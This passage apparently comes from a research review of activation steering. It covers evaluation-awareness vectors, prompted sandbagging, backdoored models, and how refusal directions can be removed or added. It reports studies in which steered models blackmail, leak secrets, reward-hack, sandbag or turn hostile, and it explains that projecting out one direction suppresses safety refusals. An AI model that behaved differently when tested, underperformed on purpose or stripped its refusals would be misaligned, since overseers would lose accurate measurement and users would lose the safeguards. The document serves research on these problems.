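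Still, the team thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably do reveal real differences in how models behave when tested, though it calls for more work before anyone relies on them. The results are consistent with this view. The book vector changed both how often GLM-5 mentioned a test and how often it used blackmail, so it may have affected blackmail partly by changing the model's awareness of the test. In that case it was a poor comparison vector for this question, because a comparison vector should leave that awareness unchanged. It is equally possible that steering changed the two behaviours separately. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to test many unrelated vectors, including some that leave awareness unchanged, and see whether those also change the rate of blackmail.

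### More than one kind of awareness

Part of the difficulty is that "evaluation awareness" covers several things. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates a model's remarks that a user is testing its ability from remarks that a user is testing its boundaries. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher with the first kind of remark than with the second in every steering condition tested. A vector that lowers total awareness could therefore raise or lower compliance, depending on which kind it removes.

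Bloom's team similarly designed two of their vectors to change what GLM-5 treated as the purpose of a test, such as measuring safety or capability, without hiding that it was a test. Early results suggested that these worked at least as well as vectors meant to suppress awareness of being tested altogether.

*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered several open-weight reasoning models toward or away from test awareness. Steering changed how readily they complied with harmful requests and agreed with stereotypes, but the size and even the direction of the change varied between models. This does not prove that the vectors changed something other than test awareness, because different training could make models respond to tests in opposite ways. But since nobody knows in advance which way a model's behaviour should move, an experimenter cannot validate a vector from the direction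 of the change.

A more direct check is whether the vector changes awareness itself. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) built an evaluation-awareness vector from 16 pairs of phrases about talking to a real user or to an evaluator. Across 528 questions, steering with it clearly reduced refusals (p < 0.0001). The evidence that it reduced statements about being tested, the effect its name suggests, was weaker (p = 0.073). If steering had no effect, a drop that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. These p-values don't measure the size of either effect, but changing individual neurons linked to such statements suppressed them far more than steering did at similar refusal rates.

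### Detecting a test and underperforming on purpose

One of the main fears about evaluation awareness is that a model might recognise a test of dangerous abilities and hide them by deliberately underperforming, which is called sandbagging. An independent researcher examined whether an evaluation-awareness direction in Llama 3.1 8B causes sandbagging or only detects that a prompt describes a test.

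The researcher wrote each question in four versions, combining test or deployment with benchmark or natural style, to keep format out of the vector. Detection quality is the probability that the direction scores a random test prompt above a random deployment prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a late layer, detection quality was 0.99 on wordings like those used to make the vector, but only about 0.64 on new wordings, no better than the comparison directions. An earlier layer reached 0.90 on new wordings. The late-layer direction apparently reflected particular phrases in the training prompts, which became clear only when it was tested on new wordings.

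The researcher then steered the model while it was sandbagging, using success criteria set in advance. At the earlier layer, going from the strongest negative to the strongest positive steering changed accuracy by 1.77 percentage points, short of the required 5. About one in five random directions did at least as well (p = 0.20). Steering the late layer produced a larger change of 11.3 points, but it had the wrong sign, and random directions changed accuracy just as much.

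This null result has two weaknesses. First, the steering was weak and barely changed the model's output probabilities on harmless prompts. The researcher acknowledges this and plans to try greater strengths. Second, a prompt induced the sandbagging. A model may not need to assess whether it is being tested in order to follow such a prompt, so the direction could be irrelevant here and still matter when a model underperforms without being prompted to.

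The direction also failed to predict which questions the model would sandbag (0.54, close to chance). This is weak evidence about the direction, because two ways of identifying the sandbagged questions agreed on only 82 of 153.

### Who grades, and what counts

The forum experiment on automated grading, mentioned in the introduction, shows how to test whether a vector's name explains its effects. It used 270 contrast pairs, in which a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model read either that a script would check its answer or that a person would rate it. Steering toward script grading made the model more likely to let someone die in one test scenario and to leak company secrets in another. In text adventures, it sought more power and killed more often, but deceived others less. It also resorted to blackmail slightly less often in a third scenario, so the vector did not make all of the model's behavior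 worse.

The researchers suspect that the model has a distinct, less aligned persona for tasks that a machine grades. Readers suggested instead that the model might treat these tasks as games with no real stakes, or that the vector might contain a general contrast between machines and humans.

One reader noticed that the pairs varied two things at once, who grades the answer and what counts as a good one. A script checks whether the answer is correct, while a person judges its overall quality. The reader wrote prompts for all four combinations of machine (M) or human (H) with correctness (C) or quality (Q), and calculated

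evaluator direction = [(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)] / 2

criterion direction = [(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)] / 2

Here MC is the mean activation for a machine that checks correctness, and so on. The two directions add up to MC − HQ, the original contrast. Because they overlap, the reader removed from each direction the component that lies along the other before steering. The table gives results for steering negatively and positively at equal strength, where positive means toward a machine grader or toward correctness.

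| Vector | Lets someone die | Leaks secrets | Reward-hacking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% / 84% | 34% / 92% | 5 / 32 |
| Evaluator only | 32% / 74% | 82% / 90% | 8 / 30 |
| Criterion only | 22% / 92% | 38% / 92% | 11 / 16 |
| Random | 54% / 36% | 94% / 48% | 17 / 14 |

The reward-hacking gap measures how far answers exploit a flawed grading rule at the expense of real quality. The grader's identity seems to account for most of the effect on this gap, and the grading criterion for most of the effect on leaking. Both affect whether the model lets someone die, so no single name describes the effects in all three columns.

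The random vector moved the reward-hacking gap by 3 points, compared with 27 for the original vector, so that effect looks specific to the original. But the random vector changed leaking by 46 percentage points, compared with 58 for the original, and at a lower strength both changed it by 16 points. A decision such as whether to leak secrets may be so close that almost any disturbance changes it. One random vector is too few to show how common such large effects are.

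Comparing the original vector with two others partly addressed the readers' other suggestion. Its cosine similarity was about 0.54 with a general machine-versus-human vector that did not involve grading, but only 0.02 with a vector for ruthless versus ethical conduct. The model became more ruthless in several tests even though the two vectors were nearly perpendicular. An experimenter therefore can't rule out side effects by checking that a vector is perpendicular to the vectors for unwanted traits.

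The original researchers also built a vector from prompts that mentioned a human grader and prompts that mentioned no grader. Steering toward the human grader made the model behave better in the scenarios, but steering away did not make it behave worse. The researchers infer that the harm comes mostly from the idea of a machine grader. They agreed with another reader that they should also test unrelated contrasts, such as a top shelf and a bottom shelf.

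### Switching off hidden behaviour

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. Someone who downloads a modified model from a stranger cannot easily tell whether it has one. Researchers who test steering on backdoors can know the target behaviour in advance, as Hua and colleagues did. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters.

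Harabor and colleagues began with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. Anthropic had earlier reported that simple probes can detect "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears. Harabor's team built a direction from the six questions used in that work and steered along it. This worked no better than steering along random directions, and no single push disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models.

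A direction built from the trigger itself worked better. Harabor and colleagues point out that this has little practical value, because a user would not know the trigger. But it shows that steering could affect the backdoors, so the probe direction's failure was not just a failure of steering in general. The sandbagging study offers no such comparison, because it found no direction that clearly worked better than random ones.

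The result also fits Billa's finding that a classifier can detect differences that the model does not use. The probe direction may capture a weak signal of the backdoor that does not affect later layers.

### One vector, four tasks

Even a vector that passes all of these comparisons at one steering strength may not steer toward the same concept at another. Hewitt's counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis are extreme cases. In one, a single vector steers the model toward four different tasks at four strengths. In another, the sum of two other vectors steers it toward a task unrelated to either vector's own.

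One of the four tasks was to write with negative sentiment. Hewitt found the vectors by gradient descent, adjusting them step by step to make the desired answers more likely. The training objective also included a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the steered model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's.

It may seem strange that later layers can treat two strengths of one unit vector, such as 2v and 6v, as unrelated instructions, but this takes only a few neurons. In simplified form, a neuron outputs max(0, c − t), where c is the activation's component along v and t is a threshold. Consider the combination

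max(0, c − 1) − 2 × max(0, c − 2) + max(0, c − 3)

At c = 2 the sum is 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. At c = 4 it is 3 − 4 + 1 = 0, and it stays at 0 for any larger c. The combined output of these three neurons is therefore nonzero only when c is between 1 and 3. Three other neurons could produce a combined output only when c is between 5 and 7, and that output could promote something else.

Hewitt had to search for these vectors, so they show that a model can respond to a direction in this way, but not how often it responds this way to ordinary steering vectors. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear. Hewitt notes that vectors found by gradient descent generally steer better than averages of activations, so dismissing trained vectors as unnatural would exclude some of the most effective steering vectors. GLM-5's uneven response to steering strength also suggests that the effects of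 ordinary contrast vectors do not always grow steadily as strength increases.

A vector that acts like "honesty" at one strength needs a new test before anyone doubles the strength or adds a second vector. Hewitt advises researchers to expect complex responses to any intervention and to rely on strong evaluations.

### Controls for a convincing experiment

A convincing experiment needs many comparison vectors. If the real vector beats all n of them, the p-value can be no lower than 1/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for a single comparison vector. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 takes at least 19, and the 24 in the sandbagging study allowed a minimum of 0.04. Some of the comparison vectors should come from unrelated contrast pairs, made in the same way and with the same number of pairs as the real vector. Matching the vectors' lengths is not quite enough, because vectors of the same length can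 disturb a model to different degrees. Comparing how much each vector changes the model's predictions on ordinary text, measured by KL divergence, would show whether the real vector is simply more disruptive.

Experimenters should measure the named concept separately from the behaviour it supposedly causes. If steering changes how often a model refuses but barely changes its awareness of being tested, that awareness is unlikely to explain the change in refusals. Counting how often the model says it is being tested is an imperfect measure of awareness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. A second measure, such as a probe tested on new wordings, makes the check more convincing.

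It also helps to apply the same vector where the concept should make no difference. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* used this check to test whether injected concepts merely make Claude say yes. Lindsey injected the same vectors while Claude Opus 4.1 answered unrelated questions to which it normally says no, and found no increase in yes answers. The choice of questions matters a great deal, because the bias that Lederman and Mahowald found in Qwen showed up mainly on questions worded like the original. The most useful control questions therefore differ from the original only in whether the concept should affect the answer.

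The contrast pairs need their own control. Varying the intended difference and the most likely unintended one independently, as in the four-way designs for grading and for test formats, shows which one drives the effect. Testing several independently written sets of pairs would show whether the effect depends on the concept or on one particular set of sentences.

Experimenters can try many combinations of sign, strength, layer and scoring, any of which might give a striking result, so they should decide in advance which combination will count. A positive control, a case in which steering ought to work, protects against the opposite error of missing a real effect. The sandbagging researcher ran a simple check of this sort before the main experiment. Both the honest and the sandbagging model scored exactly zero because the scoring code was comparing letters with numbers. Without the check,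 every accuracy figure in the study would have been zero.

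## Why can refusal be switched off along one direction?

Steering has worked more consistently on refusal than on any other behaviour. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found a direction whose removal suppressed refusals of harmful requests. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests as well. Several other groups have since repeated the result.

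### Two tests of one direction

The refusal direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. The projection from the introduction, h − (h·v)v, removes it from an activation h.

Neither removing the refusal direction nor adding it would be convincing evidence alone. If researchers only remove it, refusals may disappear because the edit has damaged the model's ability to understand the request. If they only add it, they may be producing refusal phrases through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Together, the results make both explanations less likely. Damaged comprehension wouldn't explain why adding the direction produces fluent refusals of harmless requests, and Arditi and colleagues found that removing it hardly changed scores on most general benchmarks, apart from a test of truthfulness. If the model didn't normally use the direction,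 removing it shouldn't stop ordinary refusals. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a direction as a test of whether it is sufficient for a behaviour, and removing it as a way to get evidence that it is necessary.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) repeated both tests on three newer models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The results of both tests also depend on which direction is used. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations instead of adding a vector, reports that random directions had little or no effect in five of six models.

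### More than one direction

More than one direction can pass both tests. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of two signals exceeds 4, and each signal has its own direction. A harmful request produces signals of 3 and 3. Removing either signal leaves a sum of 3, so the model answers. A harmless request produces signals of 0.5 and 0.5. Adding 4 to either signal raises the sum to 5, so the model refuses. Each direction passes both tests, even though refusal depends on both signals.

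Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that real models do have several such directions. They searched for them by gradient descent instead of averaging activations, and the search led to whole cones of directions that control refusal. A cone consists of all combinations

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which the b's are perpendicular unit vectors and no λ is negative. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8), because a negative weight could work against refusal.

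Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The evidence is weaker for the larger cones, because as the number of dimensions rose, more of the 256 directions they drew from each cone had little effect when removed. This increase was smaller in large Qwen models than in small ones, perhaps because the large models' wider residual streams leave room for more distinct directions.

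Perpendicular directions need not be independent. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed a direction perpendicular to the standard one, the standard one also became weaker in later layers, and removing the standard one weakened the other. They therefore looked for directions that do not affect each other in this way at any layer, and found several, each typically weaker than the last. Removing several at once suppressed more refusals than removing one, which suggests that these directions capture different parts of the mechanism.

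Hewitt's counterexamples are a reason for caution here, since gradient descent can find directions that a model never uses in ordinary operation. Wollschläger and colleagues partly answered this by showing that text added to a prompt can weaken one of their independent directions, so input can at least affect it. They also acknowledge that they trained all their directions toward the same target answers, which they had produced with the standard direction. The search may therefore have favoured other ways of producing the same result.

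In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested whether different reasons for refusing have different directions. They made one direction for each of 11 kinds of prompt, including harmful requests, questions too incomplete to answer and questions that treat the model as a person. Pairs of directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model made it refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. The wording of the refusals depended on the direction. One direction made the model stress that it is not human, and another made it write short expressions of confusion.

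Removing directions had less uniform effects. A direction made from one kind of refusal usually eliminated few refusals across the whole test set, while one made from all 11 kinds eliminated 69.5% to 87.1%, depending on the model. Joad and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal has a shared core with more specialised parts around it. They also report that removing the safety direction nearly ended safety refusals, but in Gemma it eliminated only 1.8% of refusals on the combined set. These results are hard to reconcile unless the test prompts differed a great deal.

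Cheng and colleagues offer a possible explanation for how many directions can produce one response. They traced which connections inside the model carry the effect of a refusal vector. About a tenth of the connections recovered 85% of the effect, and the rest recovered almost none. They then compared vectors made by three methods. These vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but they worked through largely the same connections, with an overlap of roughly 90% or more. Apparently different directions can feed into one pathway, much as the two signals in the toy example feed into one sum. But the comparison covers only two small models, and the vectors were not chosen to be independent, so some of Wollschläger and colleagues' directions may still use other pathways.

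### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the refusal direction mostly represents the decision to refuse. Because the direction comes from a contrast between harmful and harmless requests, it could instead represent harm itself, in which case removing it would make the model unable to detect that a request is harmful.

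One experiment examined harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless requests that it had refused. At the end of the user's request, the activations for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests. Just before the answer began, they resembled those for other accepted requests. The activations for refused harmless requests resembled those for other harmless requests at the first point and those for other refused requests at the second. The model therefore seems to represent harmfulness first and refusal slightly later, and either can occur without the other.

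The forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports a causal test. The researchers gave the model a harmless request and asked whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. The unsteered model answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, steering along it should also have changed the answer to "Certainly". However, "No" is also a typical start to a refusal, so steering toward refusal might have hidden a small change in the model's judgement.

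Three papers from 2026 extend the distinction between harmfulness and refusal to other models. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* examines a multilingual model in which harm is detectable in the middle of the network and the change that accompanies refusal grows toward the end. The cosine similarity between the two never exceeded 0.10 in absolute value. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports 0.16 for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and *HARC* also describes harmfulness and refusal as separable. Low cosines are only modest evidence, because perpendicular directions still influenced each other in Wollschläger and colleagues' experiments. The question about harm is better evidence because it shows that the two directions have different effects.

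Models may also differ in what triggers a refusal. Of the four models in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, two responded specifically to harm, though the evidence for one of them is only correlational. A third responded to moral content more broadly, and the fourth did not clearly fit either description.

If harm and refusal are separate, a model that has lost its refusals may still recognise harmful requests. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests stopped them from refusing but barely changed their internal judgement of harm.

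### Why refusal is easier to control than other behaviours

One explanation is that removing a behaviour is easier than producing one. Disrupting any signal a behaviour depends on stops it, but producing it may require many parts of the model to work together. The clearest demonstration is a factual recall experiment in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025), which tried to make a small Gemma model replace one answer with another, such as Austin, the capital of Texas, with Sacramento, the capital of California. The experiment suppressed features connected with the old answer and strengthened features connected with the new one. As a control, it did the same with randomly chosen features. Depending on the topic, the random features removed the old answer in 74% to 88% of cases but produced the new one in less than 5%.

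This comparison only partly applies to refusal. In the recall experiment, almost any sufficiently large disturbance removed the answer, but random directions rarely affect refusal. Removing refusal requires changing the right signal, though it may not require much else. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between kinds of harm, while refusal directions are more consistent. This suggests that many separate judgements of harm lead to one common signal, so an edit to that signal would affect refusal across all of them. The edit also doesn't have to create a new skill, because chat training has already taught the model to answer requests. Cheng and colleagues' shared pathway also fits this account.

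Behaviours are generally easier to remove than to produce, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because refusal is also easy to produce. Adding the refusal direction made all 13 of Arditi and colleagues' models refuse harmless requests, and in Joad and colleagues' Gemma model, adding any one of 11 directions was enough.

Refusal is not always easy to remove, either. Wang, Miehling and colleagues compared ordinary safety refusals with refusals that a model makes only because its instructions tell it to decline everything, including harmless questions. They used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One direction was enough to control safety refusals, but even five together were not enough to control instructed refusals. Removing all five had little effect in Llama, and in Qwen it also made the answers incoherent. The direction for safety refusals also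 did little to stop instructed refusals.

This favours another explanation, that safety refusal is a narrow, heavily trained response. Instructed refusals can use much the same words as safety refusals, so simple wording alone does not make a refusal easy to remove. But the comparison is flawed, because Wang, Miehling and colleagues made the safety directions by comparing harmful with harmless requests, before any answer, and the others by comparing finished refusals with finished helpful answers. The second method may have missed the signal that starts an instructed refusal. A fairer test would compare activations just before the answer, with and without the instruction.

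Arditi and colleagues found that the refusal direction already exists in base models, before chat training. Safety training may therefore strengthen an existing direction and connect it more firmly to harmful requests. Moskvoretskii and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about persona vectors, but those are less dependable, so an early origin can't explain why the refusal direction is more dependable. The reason may be that the trained response is more uniform. A refusal usually starts with the first sentence and follows a few patterns, whereas sycophancy can take many forms and increase halfway through a paragraph. Billa's results fit this explanation, since steering worked best on concepts that correspond closely to a particular next word.

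Steering refusal also looks more reliable because of how researchers chose their experiments. Tan and colleagues drew many of their behaviours at random and included the ones that steered badly in their results. Papers on refusal study one behaviour that researchers already know to be steerable. If Tan and colleagues had published only the results from their best dataset, CAA would look much more reliable.

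Some results in the refusal papers also come from selected directions or prompts. Arditi and colleagues picked each model's direction from many candidates and describe their result as an existence proof. Wollschläger and colleagues found that in many models, particularly Qwen 2.5, most directions made by averaging had side effects too large to count as successes. Cheng and colleagues traced connections only for prompts on which steering had changed the outcome, so their findings describe how steering works when it succeeds.

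This kind of selection makes refusal steering look easier than it is, but it probably does not explain the main result. Arditi and colleagues found a working direction in all 13 models, and other groups found one in newer models with different test prompts. A search through many candidates could find a direction that works by chance in one model, but is very unlikely to do so in every model tested. The number of failed attempts by hobbyists is less clear, because they tend to share only the edited models that work.

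The evidence best supports a combination of two of these explanations. Safety refusal is a uniform response that many judgements of harm can trigger through a common signal, so editing that signal can start or stop the response. The general rule that behaviours are easier to remove than to produce adds less, because it does not predict that refusals are easy to produce or that edits fail to remove refusals the model was instructed to give.

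### Answers that neither refuse nor help

Refusal is also easy to score, but the simplest method makes switching it off look more successful than it is. This method searches an answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts any answer without them as a success, even if it is useless. For example, if a model responds to a request about explosives with an unrelated recipe, the answer still counts as a success.

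Arditi and colleagues therefore also scored whether each answer was safe. After they removed the direction from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, only 1% of its answers to harmful requests contained refusal phrases, but 15% were still judged safe. So at least 14% of the answers were judged safe but contained no refusal phrases. Some of these may have been misunderstandings, and others may have been refusals in unusual words.

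Wang, Miehling and colleagues counted an attempt to remove refusal as successful only if the model answered coherently and did not refuse. This excluded gibberish, but they told the judge not to reject answers for being incorrect or unhelpful. Their success rates therefore measure how often refusal stopped, and are weak evidence of how useful the answers were to someone with a harmful purpose.

Scoring only for harm produces the opposite error, because any harmless answer can then be counted as a refusal. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) describes an audit of 200 Chinese and Hindi answers from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, all of which a judge had labelled non-harmful. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model had deflected because of the language or had failed to produce a usable answer. A steering study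 that used such a judge could count these answers as refusals too. Counting refusals, harmful answers and all other answers separately would avoid both errors.

Even with good scoring, refusal does not disappear equally from all models. Arditi and colleagues found that the edited Llama 2 models refused far more often with the standard system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, than without it. The prompt made little difference for Qwen models. The remaining refusals in Llama 2 may have depended more on the instruction than on the safety direction, like the instructed refusals that Wang, Miehling and colleagues could not remove. But in their two newer models, refusal could still be removed when the instruction was to refuse only harmful requests, so this explanation may not apply outside Llama 2.

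The effect of a refusal direction also depends on the language of the request. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that the English direction had its strongest effect in Belarusian, while the Bashkir direction had almost no effect on refusals in English. At the layer used for the comparison, the Bashkir and English directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. The Bashkir signal was strongest in much later layers. Bashkir therefore seems to have its own refusal signal, which an edit using the English direction may miss.

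## What else does steering change in a model?

Steering can change how well a model writes, how it responds to attempts at misuse and whether its answers are true. Several common tests barely detect these changes, so a model can pass them and still be noticeably worse. When Arditi and colleagues removed refusal, most of their benchmark scores hardly changed, which can make steering look more precise than it is.

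### Coherence and steering strength

Steering a model too strongly makes it write nonsense. One researcher measured the effect on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that turns a plain description, such as "be professional", into settings for sparse-autoencoder features. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Steering lowered coherence by about 0.6 points. When asked for a story about a magical forest, a model steered toward creativity began "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas". Putting the same description in the prompt left coherence intact and generally changed behaviour at least as much. Combining the two changed behaviour the most but still lowered coherence. The project took a week and covered ten goals, and the researcher treats the numbers as rough.

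Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, measured coherence over a range of steering strengths, using persona vectors for six traits, including evil, sycophancy and humour, on Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Coherence fell as steering strength increased in either direction, but it fell sooner and faster when they strengthened a trait than when they suppressed it. They attribute this to extreme personas being very different from what the model normally writes.

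Even at steering strengths that made the text incoherent, scores on the standard MMLU benchmark fell by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination. This can happen because the chance of an error grows with the length of the answer. If a steered model has a 1% chance of going off track at each token, 99% of its one-token answers stay on track, but only about 13% (0.99²⁰⁰) of its 200-token answers do.

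Perplexity did little better. It measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

Izawa and colleagues measured the perplexity of the steered text under the unsteered model. In Qwen, perplexity rose about equally in both directions, although coherence fell much more in one of them. Part of the reason may be that repetitive text is easy to predict. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a word limit, declined modestly, and only after coherence had collapsed.

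The coherence score is also flawed because the judge's instructions define invented information as incoherent, so a vector that makes a model hallucinate lowers the score by definition. The results for the five traits other than hallucination are easier to interpret.

To limit the damage, Izawa and colleagues steered only the output of three attention heads in each model. Attention heads are small components in each layer that move information between tokens. These three, all in one layer, contributed most to all six persona vectors. The researchers suspected that a vector made in the residual stream, where the output of all earlier layers mixes, includes a lot that is unrelated to the trait.

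For each place to steer, they measured the highest average trait score the model could reach while its coherence stayed at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, this score was 17.8 when they steered the residual stream, as is usual, and 60.7 when they steered the three heads. Steering the heads gave the best result of the five places in 11 of 12 conditions for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. All three exceptions in Llama involved strengthening evil, sycophancy or hallucination, so steering the heads is least dependable for the traits that matter most for safety. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, such heads were spread over several layers, which would make them harder to target.

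### Ordinary vectors and jailbreaks

A vector can weaken a model's safety training while leaving its text fluent. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) made CAA vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness, which they did not choose for any connection with refusal. They then gave six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters harmful requests, both on their own and inside two simple, well-known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Depending on the vector, the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50.

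Without a jailbreak, steering usually changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points, but there were exceptions. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave unsafe answers to 4% of plain requests without steering and to 42% with one of the personality vectors. With the same vector and a simple jailbreak, it gave unsafe answers to 80%.

A vector's name doesn't reliably predict its effect on safety. Steering toward sycophancy generally made models easier to misuse, as one might expect, but steering toward cooperation with other AI systems made them harder to misuse. The vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction was a much better predictor. For one of the jailbreaks, the correlation between this similarity and the vector's effect on unsafe answers was between −0.92 and −0.95 in the five larger models. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, each 0.1 increase in cosine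 similarity was associated with a further drop of about 12.5 percentage points in unsafe answers per unit of steering strength. In the smallest model, the correlation was only 0.15 and not statistically significant.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the overlap causes the effect. Before adding a vector, they projected the refusal direction out of it. In the five larger models, the average effect on unsafe answers shrank by only about 15% to 25%.

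Cleaning a vector in this way leaves most of the problem in place, which is surprising given how well the overlap predicted the effect. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, and that later layers may rebuild the removed component. Another possibility is that the overlap mostly marks vectors that affect refusal by some other route.

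Li and colleagues also conclude that the effects grow with model size, but in the Qwen models the effect of the same jailbreak grew only up to 14 billion parameters. The average change was 1.4 points at 3 billion parameters, 13.5 at 7 billion, 20.6 at 14 billion and 12.7 at 32 billion. They also used the same multiples of the raw vectors in every model, so the steering may not have been equally strong in each.

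A steering vector that made the model easier to misuse also made it refuse fewer harmless requests, and one that made it harder to misuse sharply increased these refusals. Both vectors seem to change how readily the model refuses requests in general. A developer who checked only whether the intended trait had changed would miss this side effect.

### A vector from one bad example

Some side effects go well beyond refusal. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky used gradient descent to fit a vector to a single example in which a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model produced harmful code. Steering the model with this vector made some of its answers to unrelated, plain-language questions hostile or authoritarian. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the steered model used the word "surveil" or a variant in up to 27 of 100 answers, depending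 on which of four such vectors was applied, while the unsteered model used it in none.

Fine-tuning on insecure code can cause the same kind of emergent misalignment, but here one example and one vector were enough. However, the vector alone often made the model refuse, so Dunefsky added a second vector that suppressed refusals. The second vector caused far less misbehaviour by itself, so it does not explain the result, although the two could be reinforcing each other. Pairing the second vector with one fitted to a harmless piece of code would show how much the misalignment depends on the harmful content.

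Steering strength also changed the kind of misbehaviour. At low strengths most answers were normal. As strength increased, the answers became less coherent and more of them showed general ill will. At the highest strengths the model mostly wrote about code and hacking, regardless of the question. A side effect can be broadest at a moderate strength, so someone who tested only the strongest setting could mistake it for a narrow one. This is an example of Hewitt's point that one vector can do different things at different strengths.

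### An edit that improved mathematics

Steering can also make a model better at a task. The clearest case is GPT-6 Astra's edit of a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, which Wang and colleagues showed to be equivalent to activation steering. Barry gives results for more than the mathematics benchmark:

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 7.9% | 48.1% |
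| GSM8K, school word problems | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Answers cut off at the length limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The last row explains the others, because looping kept the original model from finishing most of its answers. When Takehi and colleagues had Astra edit a small Gemma model that rarely loops, its mathematics did not meaningfully improve. They concluded that an edit can remove an obstacle that hides an ability but cannot add a new one. This fits an older result from *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, in which a vector trained on one arithmetic prompt made a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen base model reason step by step. The model's accuracy on other problems of the same kind rose from 11% to 63%.

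*Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports 14 editing attempts by Astra across seven benchmarks and two Qwen models. On new questions, the edits raised the smaller model's scores by 29 points in mathematics and 37 in instruction following, but by only 4 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. In six of the attempts, Astra kept the original model.

Development scores can be misleading. One edit raised the score of the larger model, which has 9 billion parameters, by 29.69 points on the mathematics questions Astra used to develop the edit, but lowered it by 0.35 points on new questions. The original model already answered 97.70% of the new questions correctly, so it had little room to improve.

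Further edits may not help even a weak model. *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026) tested five ways of improving spatial reasoning in a Qwen model that had already been edited, and none worked. With one edit by Astra, the model solved 31 of 128 problems on one test and 65 of 200 on another. It solved 34 and 69 without that edit, and 26 and 67 with a random edit of matching size. The large gain in mathematics therefore seems to depend on starting with an unusual model, one with a single severe fault that one direction could correct.

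### What removing refusal does to mathematics

Most people who edit a model's weights want to remove refusals, and usually hope nothing else changes. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tested whether anything else did in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each edited in three ways with publicly available software. Changes in score on GSM8K, a math benchmark, ranged from a gain of 1.51 points to a loss of 18.81.

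Large losses were less common than that range suggests. Seven of the nine edits changed the score by less than 2 points, which could easily be chance because each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The other two lowered it by 4.47 and 18.81 points. Scores for knowledge and common sense changed less. Even the edit that lowered the mathematics score most lowered the scores on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, by only about 1.5 points each.

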